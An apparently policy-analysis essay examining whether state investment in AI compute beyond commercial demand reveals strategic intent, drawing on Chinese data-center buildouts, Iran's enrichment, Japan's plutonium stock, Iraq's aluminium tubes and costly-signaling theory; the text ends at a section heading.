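# AI investment beyond commercial demand as an indicator of strategic intent

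## The inference from excess investment to strategic intent

Governments often judge what a rival state intends by what it builds. In the standard example, a state enriches more uranium than its reactors can use, as Iran did, and other governments suspect that it wants a nuclear bomb, or at least the ability to make one quickly. Some analysts now reason about artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, which requires large buildings, power lines and chip purchases that outsiders can see. If a state pays for much more computing power than customers want, perhaps it wants the surplus for something other than business. Excess investment would then be an indicator of strategic intent, meaning an observable fact that is more likely if the state has the intent than if it does not.

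An observer cannot tell from the outside why a local government paid for a data center that stands half empty. The state may be keeping it as a strategic reserve for a crisis or a crash programme. It could also be a failed business whose backers expected tenants who never came, or a local official may have wanted something impressive to open.

China's data centers raise the question of whether excess investment indicates strategic intent. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes Chinese towns and counties scrambling for data centers. Shatian, a small coastal town in the south, announced a plan to spend 100 billion yuan (US$14.7 billion) on a computing park on a barren island, and the little-known county of Jiashan has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan center. *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites an estimate that the country's AI computing centers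 run at about 30 percent of capacity on average.

### Compute, training and dual use

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) treats it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Of the three, outsiders have the best chance of measuring compute, because chips are physical objects and large clusters of them use a lot of electricity.

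Developers use compute in two ways. In training, a model learns from vast quantities of data, which can occupy thousands of chips at once for the most advanced models. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but a popular service produces billions of answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already took most of the world's AI compute. The split varies by developer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development, which includes training.

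The same chips can be used for training and inference, because both consist largely of the same arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. In February 2026 NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) attributed demand for a single family of chips to both. Quartz (2026) reported that Google ran both on one design until 2026, then introduced a separate chip for each. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* notes that either chip can still run various workloads; each is more efficient at one job but not limited to it. Training and inference are also becoming harder to distinguish. A model that gets more time to reason, or many attempts at a problem, can do things it otherwise could not, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run. So a count of chips does not show whether their owner is serving customers or building a new model.

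Most AI investment is capital expenditure on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The owner pays for these upfront and earns the money back over years, if at all. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for 2026 at $650 billion.

AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) notes that compute a state sets aside for climate modelling can equally run simulations for military planning, and that a model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. Hickey's main concern is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use of a technology. He rates it low to medium for compute. Satellite observations of heat, water and power consumption might show that a site is training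 a large model, but they would not show what the model is for.

Sastry and colleagues compare a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data center to an enrichment plant. But they note that enriched uranium has a fairly narrow set of possible uses, while a highly capable model has a much wider one. An observer can therefore infer more about an owner's plans from enriched uranium than from a highly capable model.

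### The argument in four premises

People who draw the inference often do it in one step. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race* cites a 2025 report by Strider, an intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. That report counted more than 250 state-backed AI data centers in China. Of the 856 organisations with a stake in them, 88 had direct links to the Chinese military, to defence contractors or to bodies under US sanctions. The article presents this building boom as part of a quest for dominance. Several assumptions lie between the count and the quest, and it helps to write them down:

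1. There is a measurable level of commercial demand for compute and AI services.
2. The state's AI investment exceeds that level.
3. No commercial or domestic explanation accounts for the excess.
4. The excess is the state's doing.

Therefore the state has a strategic purpose: it seeks security or power over other states, or protection from them.

The inference from excess investment to strategic intent is an argument by elimination. It rules out profit and domestic politics as motives and concludes that the motive is strategic. If there is a gap in any of the premises, a non-strategic motive could still explain the investment.

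Commercial demand means the compute or AI services that customers pay for now, or can reasonably be expected to pay for over the life of the asset, at a price that covers their cost. Measuring it requires unsubsidized prices, a demand forecast covering the life of the chips and buildings, and a rule for counting research, which customers don't buy directly. The rule matters because research is a large expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final runs that produced released models took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute, and 23 and 12 percent at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to things like experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. All three are businesses, so an analyst could count this spending as ordinary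 product development, but could also count most of it as surplus to demand. Whichever rule the analyst picks must apply to friendly and rival states alike.

To show that investment exceeds demand, an analyst needs a figure for capacity in the same units as the figure for demand, with an error smaller than the gap between them. Such figures are hard to find. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count, based on data on individual buildings, is more than 24 gigawatts (the industry measures size by electrical power). If a country's true demand were 10 gigawatts and estimates of its capacity ran from 2 to 30, the country could have a severe shortage or three times what it needed. American companies publish far more, but the ranges are still wide. Epoch AI estimates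 that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million top-end chips of an older standard type at the end of 2025. The range is that wide because it is unclear how Google divides its compute between the laboratory and everything else. Old figures are also little help, since the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Chinese companies rent and build a good deal of computing capacity abroad. Huxiu reports that ByteDance alone has invested more than $2.1 billion in the Malaysian state of Johor. Whether this capacity belongs in China's total depends on whether the total measures compute located in China or compute that Chinese companies can use. Demand has to be measured on the same basis, or the comparison will show a surplus or shortage that does not exist.

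The premise that nothing else explains the excess is a negative claim, and the inference depends mostly on it. To support it, an analyst would have to list the other reasons for building too much and show that, even together, they don't fully explain the excess. The obvious commercial reasons are a wrong forecast and a deliberate decision to build ahead of customers. Domestic explanations are more varied, and Huxiu offers a good one. Beijing, facing foreign restrictions on chips, wants China to be self-reliant in compute. That goal is about capability, but local officials have to show their superiors countable progress, such as money invested, racks installed or centers opened. Companies look at other measures, such as hours of chip use and the cost per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The two sets of measures aren't connected, so a center can count as a success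 for officials while its chips sit idle.

This explanation is awkward because it is only partly domestic. The aim of China's national compute policy is strategic by any ordinary definition, but the surplus, such as an empty data hall in a given county, comes from officials competing for credit. The premise is about the excess, so the competition among officials is the relevant explanation.

For excess investment to indicate a state's strategic intent, the excess must be something that would not exist without an act of that state, such as an order, a subsidy, a loan guarantee or a purchase. Its presence on the state's territory is not enough. The analyst also has to specify who "the state" is. The backers of China's local centers are mostly investment companies owned by local governments, many of them deep in debt, and a county's borrowing is weak evidence of what the national leadership wants.

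In the United States, private companies do most of the building. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the US could reassure its rivals, cites Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The awards show official interest but are tiny beside the $650 billion that four American companies announced for a single year. However, Chatham House (2026) describes commercial AI companies as increasingly embedded in defence, a trend that it and others call "patriotic tech".

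Rivals may not wait for proof that a company acts for its government. After DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. Some governments already treat commercial data centers as military targets. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) records that Iran deliberately struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026. A belief that a company acts for its government can start a conflict even if it is false, but the premise holds only if the belief is true.

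### Four grades of strategic intent

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion that the investment has "a strategic purpose" is vague. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) observes that nations and corporations are investing heavily in AI to gain a strategic advantage. A government seeking such an advantage might want anything from a strong software industry to the ability to disarm its enemies. There are at least four grades of intent to distinguish, and they call for very different responses.

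The mildest strategic aim is *economic leadership*. The state wants its companies ahead in AI and its factories, hospitals and laboratories using it, partly because wealth brings influence. Hickey notes that states that adopt a general-purpose technology across their economies tend to gain power, including military power later on. Nearly every large state has this aim. Brookings finds much of it in Chinese policy, which pushes AI into manufacturing, education and health care and has made robotics and other AI in physical machines a target of the latest five-year plan.

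A state motivated by *insurance* wants to avoid depending on foreigners, and need not want power over anyone. Sastry and colleagues explain that relying on data centers abroad, or under foreign ownership, exposes a country to espionage, sabotage, price rises and political pressure. A country that relies on foreign chips can also lose its supply, as China did when the US restricted exports in October 2022. To guard against these risks, a state may pay for capacity that makes no commercial sense in an ordinary year, much as it might keep a grain reserve.

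Another possible motive is to have an *option on decisive advantage*. Patell and Guest use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. They think it far from clear that AI could confer this, but a government might want to be ready in case it can. It would then be hedging, which means building the capacity to acquire a strategic capability quickly without deciding to acquire it. Spare compute would suit hedging and insurance equally well, so the two motives are easy to confuse.

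An *active programme* begins once a government has decided to seek such an advantage and has assigned people and money to the task. Calls in Washington for a "Manhattan Project for AI", mentioned in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, point towards such a programme. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is already a top-priority project of the Chinese party-state. Brookings, by contrast, describes China as talking about AGI less than America does and competing on efficiency and adoption. But even if the Jamestown Foundation is right, a state programme to build AGI is not necessarily a programme to dominate other states. The benefits for Beijing that the Foundation lists include closing the gap with American companies,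 which the aim of economic leadership alone would explain.

Evidence for one grade of strategic intent may not be evidence for the next. Brookings reports that after the US relaxed its controls on sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers. Beijing therefore probably wants independence from foreign suppliers, but if it were rushing to build a decisive AI system before its rivals, it would have more reason to buy every chip it could get.

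## How the nuclear inference works and where it has failed

People who cite Iran as the model for inferring a state's intent from its investments usually conflate two arguments. The technical argument is that Iran enriched uranium far past the level its power reactor uses, to a level close to what a bomb needs. The economic argument is that Iran spent heavily to make reactor fuel it could have bought more cheaply abroad. The two arguments rest on different evidence, and their track records in other countries differ greatly. The argument from excess AI investment is analogous only to the economic one.

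### Enrichment past the civilian level

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is roughly 90 percent. Iran has one working power reactor, at Bushehr. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the reactor uses Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent. Iran's own centrifuges enriched uranium to as much as 60 percent.

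Uranium enriched to 60 percent is much more than two thirds of the way to weapons grade, which is 90 percent, because most of the work goes into the early stages, when nearly all of the material is still the unwanted isotope. Vaez and Sadjadpour (2013) write in *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that a state that holds uranium at 20 percent has already cut the time it needs to get from natural uranium to weapons grade by more than 90 percent. A state that holds it at 60 percent needs even less time to finish.

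The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimated in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing the country's nuclear plants. By an IAEA yardstick that The Jerusalem Post (2025) cites, this would be enough for 10 bombs if enriched further. Most states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) while keeping the right to civilian nuclear power, and the IAEA notes that Iran is the only one of them to have produced highly enriched uranium. The National reported that in June 2026 France, Britain, Germany, the US and five other states told the UN Security Council that Iran had no credible justification for a stock of about 440 kg enriched to that level.

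The technical argument needs some care because highly enriched uranium has civilian uses. Under the shah, an American company supplied Iran with 5.15 kg of weapons-grade uranium to fuel a research reactor in Tehran. In 1987, an Argentine institute converted that reactor to use fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, so Iran's 20 percent uranium has a possible civilian explanation. But neither the Tehran reactor nor the Bushehr power plant uses uranium enriched to 60 percent.

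Judged by quantity alone, Iran's reactors could have used all the uranium it enriched. In June 2025 it had about 6,000 kg enriched to between 2 and 5 percent, the ordinary range for power reactors. A large reactor needs about 20,000 kg of such fuel a year, according to *National Fuel Stockpiles*, a 2008 article in Arms Control Today by Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, so Iran's stock would have lasted less than four months. Other governments were alarmed by the uranium enriched to 60 percent, which made up less than a twentieth of Iran's enriched uranium.

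This argument depends on someone measuring the material. The estimate of 440.9 kg has not changed since June 2025 because Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and in November 2026 it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared the day before the bombing. Inspectors have never seen it, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

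### The economic case against Iranian enrichment

The US government set out the economic argument in a 2005 briefing, *Iran's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*. Iranian officials had said that the country needed 7,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2020, about seven large reactors, so that it could export its oil rather than burn it. They planned to make the fuel at home. The US government answered that Iran lacked the uranium to do this. Its known deposits would run seven reactors for less than a year. Even with all its suspected deposits included, the supply would last about ten years, while the reactors were designed to run for 40. Vaez and Sadjadpour also arrived at about ten years using later estimates. Iran would therefore still depend on foreign uranium ore even if it made its own fuel.

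Domestic fuel would also cost more than imported fuel. The industry measures the effort of separating isotopes in separative work units (SWU), and each unit costs more at a small plant because the same staff could run a far larger one. Iran has kept its costs secret, so analysts estimate them from similar plants elsewhere. Von Hippel reports that Brazil's plant cost about $1,500 per SWU of yearly capacity, three times as much as the big new plants in France and the United States. Iran enriched on an even smaller scale, which Vaez and Sadjadpour put at 7,000 to 8,000 SWU a year in 2012, while a plant in New Mexico run by the European company Urenco had a capacity of 3 million. By von Hippel's figures, one large reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year, so Iran was doing roughly a twentieth of the work needed to fuel one.

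Iran also paid to bury its plants and defend them against air attack. The 2005 briefing estimated that Iran could save between $59 million and $161 million a year by buying fuel abroad for seven reactors. Vaez and Sadjadpour cite an estimate of nearly $125 million for the extra cost of enriching at home, and they price a year's finished fuel for one large reactor at about $55 million.

In the short term, Iran could not use its enriched uranium to fuel Bushehr. Russia had agreed to supply the reactor with fuel for ten years for $300 million, and Russia's proprietary rights barred Iran from making fuel assemblies for it during the contract. Countries with far more nuclear power have decided against enriching uranium. When Vaez and Sadjadpour wrote, Belgium had seven reactors and Sweden had ten, and both imported their fuel because they had calculated that importing was cheaper.

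Critics also questioned whether a country with the world's second-largest gas reserves should spend money on nuclear energy. According to the American briefing, Iran wasted 6.78 percent of the gas it produced in 2002, three times the world average. Investing about $2.5 billion could have cut the waste to that average and saved nearly as much energy as three Bushehr plants produce. *The Economics of Energy Independence for Iran* (Wood, Milazzo and colleagues, 2007) accepted that energy independence was a reasonable aim for Iran, but concluded that the nuclear programme would not achieve it and might delay it by taking capital away from projects that would.

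Roger Stern disagreed in the same year, suggesting that Iran's claim to need nuclear power could be genuine because its oil exports were likely to fall. Bradford (2007) rejected the idea that falling exports explained the programme in *Assessing Iran's Nuclear Power Claim*. But even if Stern was right, Iran could have run reactors without its own centrifuges, as Belgium and Sweden do.

The American officials then argued that Iran had too little uranium for a power industry but plenty for weapons, since one mine's yearly output could supply about four bombs. They found Iran's plants to be about the same size as similar ones that an unnamed state had built for a weapons programme. They also showed satellite pictures of the enrichment site at Natanz, where Iran had put the production halls underground and hidden the entrance ramp and ventilation shafts beneath dummy buildings. They concluded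 that all this was "most consistent with an intent to acquire nuclear weapons." The cost figures show that Iran's stated reason for enriching was a poor one, but the suspicion that the real reason was a bomb comes mostly from the concealment.

### Iran's replies

Iran denies that it wants a bomb. Ten days before the bombing, its mission to the UN in Vienna argued in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the NPT gives members a right to peaceful nuclear energy and does not prohibit enrichment to 60 percent. The mission added that Iran had declared all its material, that the IAEA was monitoring the 60 percent stock, and that a religious decree by the Supreme Leader forbids nuclear weapons. Apart from the decree, these points defend the legality of Iran's actions but don't explain what the material is for.

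Iran's claim to have declared everything is in dispute. Inspectors found uranium particles at sites that Iran had never declared. Iran blames sabotage for the particles. The IAEA (2025) said Iran's answers were not technically credible and concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board adopted a resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations.

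Iran's distrust of foreign suppliers has more behind it. In 1975 the shah lent $1 billion towards Eurodif, a French-led enrichment plant, in return for a right to 10 percent of its output. After the revolution of 1979 France refused to deliver. A settlement in 1991 gave Iran its money back with interest but no uranium. The US also stopped supplying fuel for the research reactor in Tehran, which had to shut down for a time. (Iran's new rulers had by then abandoned the shah's nuclear contracts themselves, so the grievance is less one-sided than it sounds.)

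A state that expects suppliers to cut it off might treat the extra cost of enrichment as an insurance premium. Von Hippel estimates that Iran would lose at least $200 million a year for each reactor idled by a lack of fuel, or $1.4 billion for seven. A premium of $59 million to $161 million is worth paying to avoid a $1.4 billion loss if the chance of a cut-off in any given year is above roughly 4 to 12 percent, and Iran had some reason to think the chance was that high. But Iran has only one reactor running, and a supplier could also refuse to sell it raw uranium.

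A stockpile of imported fuel would give similar protection. *The economics of uranium enrichment in Iran* (Natelson, 2016) recommended one, because the world had more enrichment capacity than its reactors needed and Iran could buy several loads in advance. Swiss utilities keep three to five years' worth. According to Arms Control Today, holding five years of fuel for one reactor would cost about $15 million a year in interest. For seven reactors that comes to $105 million, near the middle of the American estimate for the extra cost of fuel made in Iran, so enrichment was not obviously overpriced as insurance.

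It is also unclear whether Iran was ever really offered a stockpile of fuel. At Washington's request, Russia's contract reportedly provided for deliveries to Bushehr only as the reactor needed them, probably because Iran could have fed a stockpile into its centrifuges. But Vaez and Sadjadpour mention reports that Iran turned down offers of several years' fuel.

Once insurance counts as a legitimate reason to pay more, the economic argument shows only that Iran's enrichment was a debatable way to buy security of supply, not that it was irrational. The technical argument is unaffected, because a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent would not have kept Bushehr running.

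### Hedging

Before the bombing, the IAEA reported "no credible indications" of an ongoing undeclared structured nuclear programme in Iran, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. American intelligence had judged in 2007 that Iran halted its structured weapons programme in 2003. So Iran was spending heavily to make material that its reactors could not use, but as far as inspectors could tell, it was not turning that material into a bomb.

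Hedging accounts for both facts. A hedging state would do the slow work of enrichment in advance and leave the final steps undone. It would also accept high costs, because enrichment gives it the option of building a weapon as well as fuel. Von Hippel wrote in 2008 that some important faction in Tehran must value enrichment as a "virtual nuclear deterrent". If the US or Israel bombed the known plants, Iran could respond by quickly starting a secret weapons programme, and that prospect might discourage an attack.

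The programme's history gives this reading some support. In 1979 the revolutionaries judged nuclear power a waste of money, since a gas-fired plant cost $300 per kilowatt and Bushehr cost between $2,500 and $3,000. Ayatollah Khomeini proposed storing wheat in the unfinished buildings. Five years later, after Iraq had invaded, he approved a restart. Iranian leaders had begun to think about deterrence, but the war had also caused blackouts, and electricity was one of their reasons for restarting.

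Other motives could have produced much of the same behaviour. Iran abandoned the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in steps, starting in May 2019, a year after the US had left it. The law under which it ended the extra inspections was called the "Strategic Action Plan to Remove Sanctions", which suggests that it also wanted something to trade. Pride matters too. The Iranian government has compared its nuclear achievements to landing on the moon, and Vaez and Sadjadpour doubt that pressure or force could end a programme so entangled with pride and sunk costs. But pride explains why Iran would keep its centrifuges better than it explains why Iran would enrich uranium to 60 percent.

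An option of this kind deters other governments only if they believe the state could use it, and the same belief can make them attack first. When Israel and the US bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, they argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb.

### Japan's plutonium

Japan has long had far more nuclear capacity than its civilian programme needs without building a bomb, so excess capacity is not good evidence of a weapons plan. Some reactor operators reprocess their spent fuel, which means separating out the plutonium that forms in it, and mix the plutonium with uranium to make new fuel. Separated plutonium can also be used in weapons without enrichment.

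Japan had 44.4 tons of plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). That is only slightly less than the 45.7 tons that The Japan Times (2019) reported for the end of 2018. Japanese reactors used none of the stock in 2025. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), a government body, expects them to use about 0.7 tons in the fiscal year 2026. At that rate, the stock would last more than 60 years.

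Japan nevertheless plans to make more plutonium. A reprocessing plant at Rokkasho may recover up to 0.6 tons in fiscal 2027 and 1.4 tons in fiscal 2028, when the power companies plan to use none. The commission therefore expects the total to reach as much as 45 tons, a buildup that would be hard to justify on commercial grounds.

The official explanation, given in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy*, is that reprocessing makes better use of uranium and leaves less high-level waste, with lower radiotoxicity. The government also has a rule against holding plutonium without a specific purpose, and says all of this plutonium will eventually become reactor fuel. The commission calls the coming increase temporary, because recovered plutonium takes about four years to reach a power station as fuel. Only four reactors were running on such fuel in February 2026. The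 surplus looks like the result of a long-term plan that has too few reactors to use the plutonium.

Several facts make the stock less threatening than its size suggests. Over three quarters of it, 34.5 tons, is in Britain and France, where Japanese utilities had their spent fuel reprocessed. Japan has published its holdings every year since 1994. In June 2026 the IAEA found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity and concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use, a conclusion it cannot draw about Iran.

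Japan may also be hedging. The 9.9 tons of plutonium inside the country would be useful to a government that decided to build a weapon, whatever the reason for producing them. But one can't tell from the surplus whether Japan wants the option of a weapon or has a fuel policy that it finds hard to stop. Japan has had large amounts of separated plutonium and its own enrichment technology for decades and, as von Hippel notes, has made no move towards a bomb.

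Japan is also an awkward case for at least the crude form of the technical argument. If the test is whether a state has material that could go into a weapon, Japan fails it more clearly than Iran. The test has to be whether the material has a civilian use in the state that holds it. Japan can use its plutonium in reactors that have already run on such fuel, although doing so is slow and expensive.

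### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In Iraq, the quality of a purchase seemed excessive. American intelligence agencies learned in 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, each 81 millimetres across. UN resolutions banned Iraq from importing such tubes because they could serve as rotors, the spinning cylinders inside a gas centrifuge. They could also serve as the bodies of artillery rockets. In its first published assessment, in April 2001, the CIA said the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment.

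Much of the case rested on the tubes being better than a rocket needed. Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that their alloy, dimensions, cost and tight manufacturing tolerances far exceeded what a rocket required. They reasoned that nobody would pay for such precision in a rocket, so Iraq must have wanted the tubes for something more demanding. The US Army's specialists in conventional weapons agreed that the tubes were a poor choice for rocket bodies, which made the CIA more confident. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgment, declared that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Most of the agencies called the attempts to buy the tubes and other dual-use equipment compelling evidence.

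Analysts at the Department of Energy, the US government's main centre of nuclear expertise, had disagreed from the start. They concluded that the tubes would work badly in a centrifuge. The tubes were about half as wide as the rotor of the centrifuge that Iraq had tested in 1990. The CIA thought the tubes were made too precisely for a rocket, but some of the tolerances were two to five times looser than a centrifuge designer would want.

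The Energy Department analysts also identified a rocket that the tubes could have been meant for. Iraq had told inspectors that a factory called Nasser made 81-millimetre rockets from high-strength aluminium tubes, and inspectors had seen large numbers of the tubes there. Iraq's stock of tubes fell from 160,000 in 1989 to fewer than 67,000 in 1996, which was an ordinary reason to order more. Iraqi agents had also asked several suppliers for quotes and haggled over the price, which seemed unlikely behaviour for a secret weapons project.

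According to Brookings, engineers outside the CIA had an explanation for why Iraq wanted such good tubes for a crude weapon. They said that unskilled engineers who lack confidence in their own designs will copy a foreign rocket as exactly as they can, and an exact copy needs high-quality tubes. The tubes differed from those in American rockets, which the CIA seems to have used as its standard, but were identical to the ones Iraq had used for over a decade.

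The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that the information available at the time indicated the tubes were for conventional rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had said much the same in March 2003, the month of the invasion. After the war, American investigators in Iraq found no sign that anyone had intended the tubes for centrifuges, and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The WMD Commission found in its *Report to the President on WMDs* (2005) that the judgment about Iraq's nuclear programme had rested mainly on the tubes, and blamed the error on a failure to do proper technical analysis.

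The analysts had reason to be suspicious, because in 1991 they had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than any of them had estimated, and they were afraid of missing it again. But their suspicion made the argument hard to refute. When evidence emerged that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA suggested that the rockets were probably a cover story. Suspicion also affected the Department of Energy to some extent. It was right about the tubes but still believed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, partly because of purchases of magnets and balancing machines that also had other uses.

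### Which argument carries the weight

Peaceful states overpay for nuclear fuel cycles often enough that overpaying reveals little about a state's intent. In 1998, Japan's new enrichment plant was reportedly producing at $150 per SWU, while the world price was about $85. Brazil gave up its nuclear weapon ambitions in 1991 but went on to build an enrichment plant that might never make money. A state that wants a bomb will probably have an uneconomic fuel cycle, but a state that wants prestige or security of supply may have one too, so the likelihood ratio is modest.

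The economic benchmark also changes over time. By 2008 the world price of enrichment had risen to about $150 per SWU, close to Brazil's estimated cost of $147. The Brazilian plant would break even at that price and lose money at the earlier, lower one, with no change in Brazil's intentions. Iran's uranium reserves are also uncertain. The country announced new discoveries in 2013, soon after it began to explore in earnest. Prices and reserves don't affect the evidence from Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium, which Bushehr cannot use as fuel.

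The inference therefore rests mainly on the technical argument, but only in the narrower form that the cases of Japan and Iraq require. Analysts must ask what the material or equipment is suited to, and whether this particular state has a civilian or conventional use for it. The Department of Energy reached the right answer about the tubes by asking this, while the CIA relied on their cost and quality and reached the wrong one. Nobody has named a civilian use for Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium that persuades the governments asking. This shows that Iran gave itself the means to make weapons-grade uranium quickly, but not whether it had decided to build a weapon. To judge that, inspectors look at other things, such as undeclared sites and work on the weapon itself.

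Economic analysis can still test an official story. Iran said that it enriched uranium for energy independence, and Wood and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that enrichment would achieve it. Those doubts should make an observer take other motives more seriously, but they don't show which one is correct. In Iran's case, the 60 percent stock and the hidden sites narrowed the possibilities. An analyst who finds more data centers than customers has no equivalent of the 60 percent stock, because no known quantity or type of compute is useful only for strategic purposes.

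## How much an observation can reveal about intent

Uranium enriched to 60 percent is stronger evidence of intent than surplus computing power because it rarely has an innocent explanation. Political scientists have long argued about which observations one government can use to infer another's intentions. A simple rule from probability theory shows how much an observation should change an observer's mind.

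### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is something a state says or does to tell others about its intentions, such as a diplomatic note or a minister's speech. A dishonest state can usually send the same signal as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers believe the state cannot fake. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of his work, faking it may require too great a sacrifice, or the behaviour may be too much a part of what the state is.

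The German naval buildup before the First World War produced both signals and indices. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) recounts that in 1907 the Kaiser told a reporter that Germany was building its navy against the Japanese. This claim was a signal, since any German government could have made it whatever the ships were for, and it only made relations with Britain worse. The ships were an index because they were much harder to fake. In AI, a ministry's statement that a new data center will serve local businesses is a signal. The electricity the center draws is closer to an index, at least of how hard its chips are working.

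Whether something counts as an index depends on what the observer believes. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the example of social unrest. An official who thinks that governments start wars to distract their citizens will treat unrest in a rival state as an index of coming aggression, while a colleague who rejects that theory will not. Similarly, an idle data center is an index of strategic intent only to someone who already thinks that states rarely build one for other reasons.

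Words alone can also be informative if saying them is dangerous. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat conveys information when it could cause a wider breach in relations. A government that announced a programme to dominate its rivals through AI would invite export controls and competing programmes, so observers should probably believe a government that did so. They would learn little from a denial, because a government with such a programme would also deny it.

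### Why waste can be informative

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a leader can make a signal costly, and therefore more believable. A leader can tie hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish the leader for breaking. A leader can also sink costs by paying for something upfront, such as mobilizing troops, so that the state bears the cost whatever happens next.

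Sunk costs work as a signal because states that care more about a goal will pay more for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a determined state would gain $100 billion by convincing a rival of its determination, while a half-hearted state would gain only $10 billion by doing so. Spending $30 billion on something useless would make sense only for the determined state, so a rival that sees the spending can infer which state it faces. The spending has to be wasteful in this example, because the half-hearted state would also spend the $30 billion if it earned a commercial return. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

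Excess AI investment is a sunk-cost signal of intent only if the spender knowingly accepts the cost. An investor who builds a data center expecting tenants and then loses money has shown only a willingness to take risks for profit. The cost also has to fall on whoever's intent is in question, so a county's debts are not a sunk-cost signal from the national leadership.

A large sacrifice also shows how much a state cares more clearly than what it cares about. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) discuss whether America should pay to keep its ability to limit the damage China could do in a nuclear war, chiefly by destroying Chinese missiles before launch. They accept that such large investments could show China how much America values protecting its allies. But China could also see the spending as a sign of hostility, and Glaser and Fetter think it is more likely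 to do harm than good.

Compute is also an imperfect example of waste because it remains useful. Slantchev similarly argues that military mobilization both sinks costs and ties hands, so a theory that treats it only as money spent leaves out part of its effect. Surplus chips make a state's later training runs cheaper and quicker, so buying them may matter to a rival even if nobody meant the purchase as a message.

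The timing of costs may matter too. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds installment costs, which a state pays over time, and reducible costs, which it may later recover in part. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could when the costs were low. A government that builds an empty data center may have made a mistake, but if it knows the center is empty and keeps paying installment costs such as power and replacement chips, it is more likely to have a use for the center.

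### Arming beyond what security requires

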